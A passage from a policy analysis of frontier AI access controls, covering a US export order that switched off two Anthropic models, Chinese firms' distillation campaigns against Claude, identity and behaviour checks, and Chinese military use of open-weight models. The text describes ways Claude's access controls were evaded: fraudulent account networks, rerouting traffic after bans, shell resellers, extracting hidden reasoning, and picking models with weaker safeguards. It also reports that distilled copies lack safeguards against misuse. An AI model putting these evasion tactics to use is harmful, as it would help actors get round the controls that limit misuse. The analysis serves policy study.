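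This use of export law also makes it easy to punish a company for other reasons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The pressure on OpenAI is some evidence that the administration was not only pursuing a feud with Anthropic. Published criteria would help show whether it was, and Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process.

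### What allied governments did

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. An allied ministry that relied on the model would have had no warning and no right of appeal, and its contract with Anthropic could not have overridden an American export order.

Allied governments do not seem to have won any public concession. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian in June, while the models were off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, says they did not discuss the order or reach any conclusive result. Washington lifted the order on 30 June after talks with Anthropic.

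Their longer-term response is to build more of their own technology. The European Commission has announced a "technological sovereignty" package, which includes support for open-source AI and a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans this large take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the June order probably strengthened the case for them more than it caused them.

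RUSI also expects more countries to rely on open-weight models and accept that these are somewhat behind the best hosted ones. The gap may matter little for summarising documents or translating messages, but it would matter more for searching software for flaws, where RUSI thinks the best closed models keep some advantage. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing can't switch off a model that a government has downloaded, but the government still has to test it for hidden faults and may depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

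A supplier can also promise to resist an order to cut off service. In 2025 Microsoft told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise is better than none, but a lawsuit helps customers only if the service stays on while the judges decide. Anthropic disagreed with its order but still switched off both models within hours.

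## Access from China through accounts, resellers and copied models

Anthropic obeyed the June order by switching off two models for everyone. Keeping out only Chinese users is harder, because a supplier must find them among many millions of others while the service keeps running.

### Bans by location and by owner

OpenAI did not list mainland China among the places where customers could use its API, but many developers there used it anyway. On 9 July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries not on its list. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, said at the time that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China. Google also leaves mainland China off the list of places where developers may use its Gemini API.

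Rules of this kind depend on where the user is, so the Singapore office of a Chinese company can satisfy them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China either, and on 5 September 2025 it also banned companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve. It argued that the law in such countries can force a company to share data with the intelligence services.

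Ownership is harder to establish than location. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Tokyo. The Chinese company is entitled to only 36 percent of the Tokyo firm's profits, yet it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The supplier has to find out who owns the holding company, then decide whether share of profits or voting control counts.

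False identities, stolen credentials and resellers weaken both kinds of ban. A reseller's customers never deal with the supplier, so the supplier's customer checks do not cover them.

### The distillation campaigns

The best evidence of how much traffic gets past the bans comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told two senators in a letter that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

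The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The last column here divides each total by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Kimi | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
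| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba makes up about four-fifths of the total. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. It also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building the systems where it trains its own models.

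Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning accounts does not prevent such purchases, because the buyer doesn't need an account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' conversations with them.

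Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably worked for the Chinese armed forces, loaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's ban failed even though the user had not tried to get around it, but the user also revealed a surveillance target to an American company that shares intelligence with governments. In another case, DeepSeek passed on requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

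The US government makes similar accusations. In April the White House accused groups based mostly in China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models. Five of the companies are also in Anthropic's report. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the models each company allegedly copied, which for DeepSeek included Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying (Defense One, 2026), which is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered it.

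### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied that distillation explained its Kimi K3 model's gains and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which was among the companies accused three months later. Tian thinks Anthropic wants to hold back China's technology.

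China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence", in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying.

The timing argument has some force against the White House's claim, reported in The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing Kimi K3. Fable had been public for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and Anthropic's own account of Moonshot mainly concerns the older Opus models. The argument is much weaker against copying that allegedly began in 2024 or 2025, which would have left plenty of time to train new models on the answers.

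Anthropic counted the exchanges itself, competes with the companies it accuses, and wants Congress to penalise distillation and tighten controls on chips. The advisory lends some support to Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have taken much of their data from the suppliers. Beijing seems to take at least part of the report seriously. It has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over customer data that reached Claude, according to The Information, as relayed in NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*.

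People who accept that Chinese developers copied US models disagree about how much it helped them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both views.

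### What a copy keeps and what it lacks

When a supplier closes an account, the user loses access to the model, but a developer that has saved the model's answers can still train its own model on them. The supplier cannot take back the answers or the finished model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can get the copied skills, including armies that never had an account.

Even a small number of one model's answers can be useful for training another. The Straits Times reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

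Large collections are also fairly cheap. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the output would cost about $7.6 million. Processing the prompts would add to this, perhaps by a lot, but the total would still be small for a company of Alibaba's size. DeepSeek became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million, but the American agencies say that figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

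A model trained on another model's answers learns best what those answers demonstrate. This method, called distillation, cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs a good model of its own to start from. Building that model requires pretraining, a long training run on a great many chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect the later stage, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so they slow interim releases first. Limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship model. A copy also does not gain the original's later improvements unless the developer collects more answers.

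Suppliers withhold some of the output that is most useful for copying their models. Claude's users, for example, see a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text, though Anthropic admits that some companies found ways to extract more. A copied model lacks Claude's safeguards against misuse. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when few of the answers it was trained on concerned those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

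Defences against distillation may have begun to work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because these defences had improved, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company still released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of a smaller existing model, that month.

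Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Earlier in the year, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One supplier's safeguards are therefore less useful if a competitor offers a nearly equivalent model with weaker ones.

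### Knowing the customer

Banks have to establish who their customers are before doing business with them, under "know your customer" rules. A similar rule for hosted models would require the supplier to collect an identity document or company registration, trace a company's owners, check the names against government lists, and repeat the checks when ownership changes. It would also have to make resellers and cloud companies do the same for their own customers, because otherwise a banned user could buy from them.

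Suppliers already check some customers' identities voluntarily. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before letting them use some of its advanced models through the API. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide that proof.

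No general American rule requires such checks for access to hosted models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the proposal concerned rented servers and does not appear to have taken effect. The November 2026 rule on rented chips indirectly requires data centres to find out where their large customers are headquartered. The Remote Access Security Act, which had not become law by mid-November, would cover foreigners' use of controlled technology through a cloud service when that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

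The US government has also threatened to punish those who copy models directly. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, would be "on the table" for large-scale covert distillation. By mid-October the government had listed nobody for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

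Mandatory checks would also shut out some honest users. Suppose a supplier has 5 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and an identity check catches 80 percent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the honest ones. It would reject 20,000 fraudulent accounts and 99,500 honest ones, so about five out of six rejected accounts would be honest. Some of those customers would win an appeal after a delay, and others would go to a competitor. The check would also miss 5,000 fraudulent accounts, more than the roughly 3,500 that Alibaba used at its busiest.

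Customers who pass an identity check would lose some privacy, because the supplier would hold copies of their passports as well as their prompts. Dissidents and journalists would face a serious risk if someone broke into the supplier's systems or a government demanded the records. A student without a passport, or a small company whose owner lives in a restricted country, might not get an account.

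Very strict checks seem to work when a supplier has few customers. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which it offers only to selected organisations, and only about 40 of them received the first version. A supplier could hardly vet millions of customers as thoroughly, and might lose most of its business if it tried.

### Watching behaviour

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be sending the requests. A thief with a real company's stolen credentials can get access even if the supplier checked that company properly. Behaviour checks examine the requests for signs of misuse, so they can detect the thief even if the supplier doesn't know the thief's nationality.

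The supplier often has to look at many accounts together, because the traffic from each one can look ordinary. At its busiest, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. That is a lot for a person but not necessarily for a coding agent. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account a day, which looks like occasional use by one person. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against all of them at once.

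Behaviour checks require the supplier to store and analyse prompts, which customers with confidential information dislike. The supplier also usually notices a campaign only after answering many of its requests. A university that tests a model on thousands of problems may look like a company copying it.

These checks detect distillation better than most state uses. A laboratory that collects millions of answers produces unusual traffic, while an analyst who translates 20 documents a day from one account looks like an ordinary customer. Hacking is easier to detect than translation because the requests themselves look suspicious. When both the volume and the task look ordinary, the supplier can check little except the user's identity, and an intelligence service is presumably better than most users at obtaining a false one.

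Using both kinds of check makes sense if the supplier asks more of riskier customers. The supplier could let anyone ask a chatbot for help with an essay, require identification from customers who want to send millions of requests, and reserve the strongest hacking abilities for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI already do a version of this. This approach limits the harm to ordinary users but does not stop a state that needs only ordinary help.

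### Chinese military use of open-weight models

The Chinese armed forces can also avoid these checks entirely by running an open-weight model. Public evidence that they do so goes back to June 2024, when six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for military questions that they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Sciences. Meta called the use unauthorised, since its licence forbade military work, but it could not withdraw weights the researchers had already downloaded. The researchers did not show that anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

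Chinese models have since become the more natural choice for the Chinese armed forces. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen of their tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen. A US official had said in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the armed forces and related defence organisations, though Reuters could not verify the count. A tender shows an intention to buy, so these records are much better evidence of interest in the models than of working tools.

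The US government nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for allegedly supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid a quarrel before President Trump met Xi Jinping (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, which Alibaba is challenging in court. Neither blacklisting DeepSeek nor listing Alibaba would affect copies of their models that have already been downloaded.

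A military user has to supply the hardware to run these models. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, needs ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.5, planned at about 3 trillion parameters, would need 38. A headquarters can run either, and its prompts then stay on its own network. After the Chengdu case, a Chinese officer with secret data has good reason to prefer running a model this way to using Kimi's hosted service.

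### How much time a ban buys

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

A perfect ban on access to hosted models delays a rival roughly until an open-weight model can do the same task. If a hosted model can do a new task today and an open-weight model will be able to do it in four months, a ban that starts today denies the rival four months of use. A ban that starts in three months denies it one month, and a ban that starts after four months denies it nothing. A ban would not delay the rival on work that an open-weight model already does well enough, such as summarising reports or naming the type of site in a satellite image.

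A four-month delay may still help cyber defence. If defenders get a new model first, they can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one, provided they install the fixes. A ban that lasted for years would give defenders this head start again with each new model. The delay hardly matters for a missile programme that takes ten years, especially as the engineers can start with a weaker model.

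The lag is an average across tasks, so it can be longer or shorter for a particular task. In Anthropic's drone simulator, Kimi K3 was nearly as good as Opus 5 at dropping a weight on a marked spot, but it hit a parked car far less often than Opus 5 did. Nobody knows how many months an open-weight model would need to close that gap. An army may also get a Chinese model before its developer publishes it, which would shorten the lag.

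A ban could cause a longer delay if it also slowed the development of open-weight models. If those models depend on distillation as much as the US government says, blocking the people who copy frontier models would make open-weight models lag further behind. The effect would be smaller if distillation matters less, as people who work with Chinese developers say.

Limits on computing power may leave users of Chinese models further behind. According to people familiar with Moonshot's plans, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its users would be about three months further behind than now. Chan expects the gap with the United States to widen in the near term, but thinks Chinese developers could become less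 vulnerable to foreign restrictions as they move to Chinese chips.
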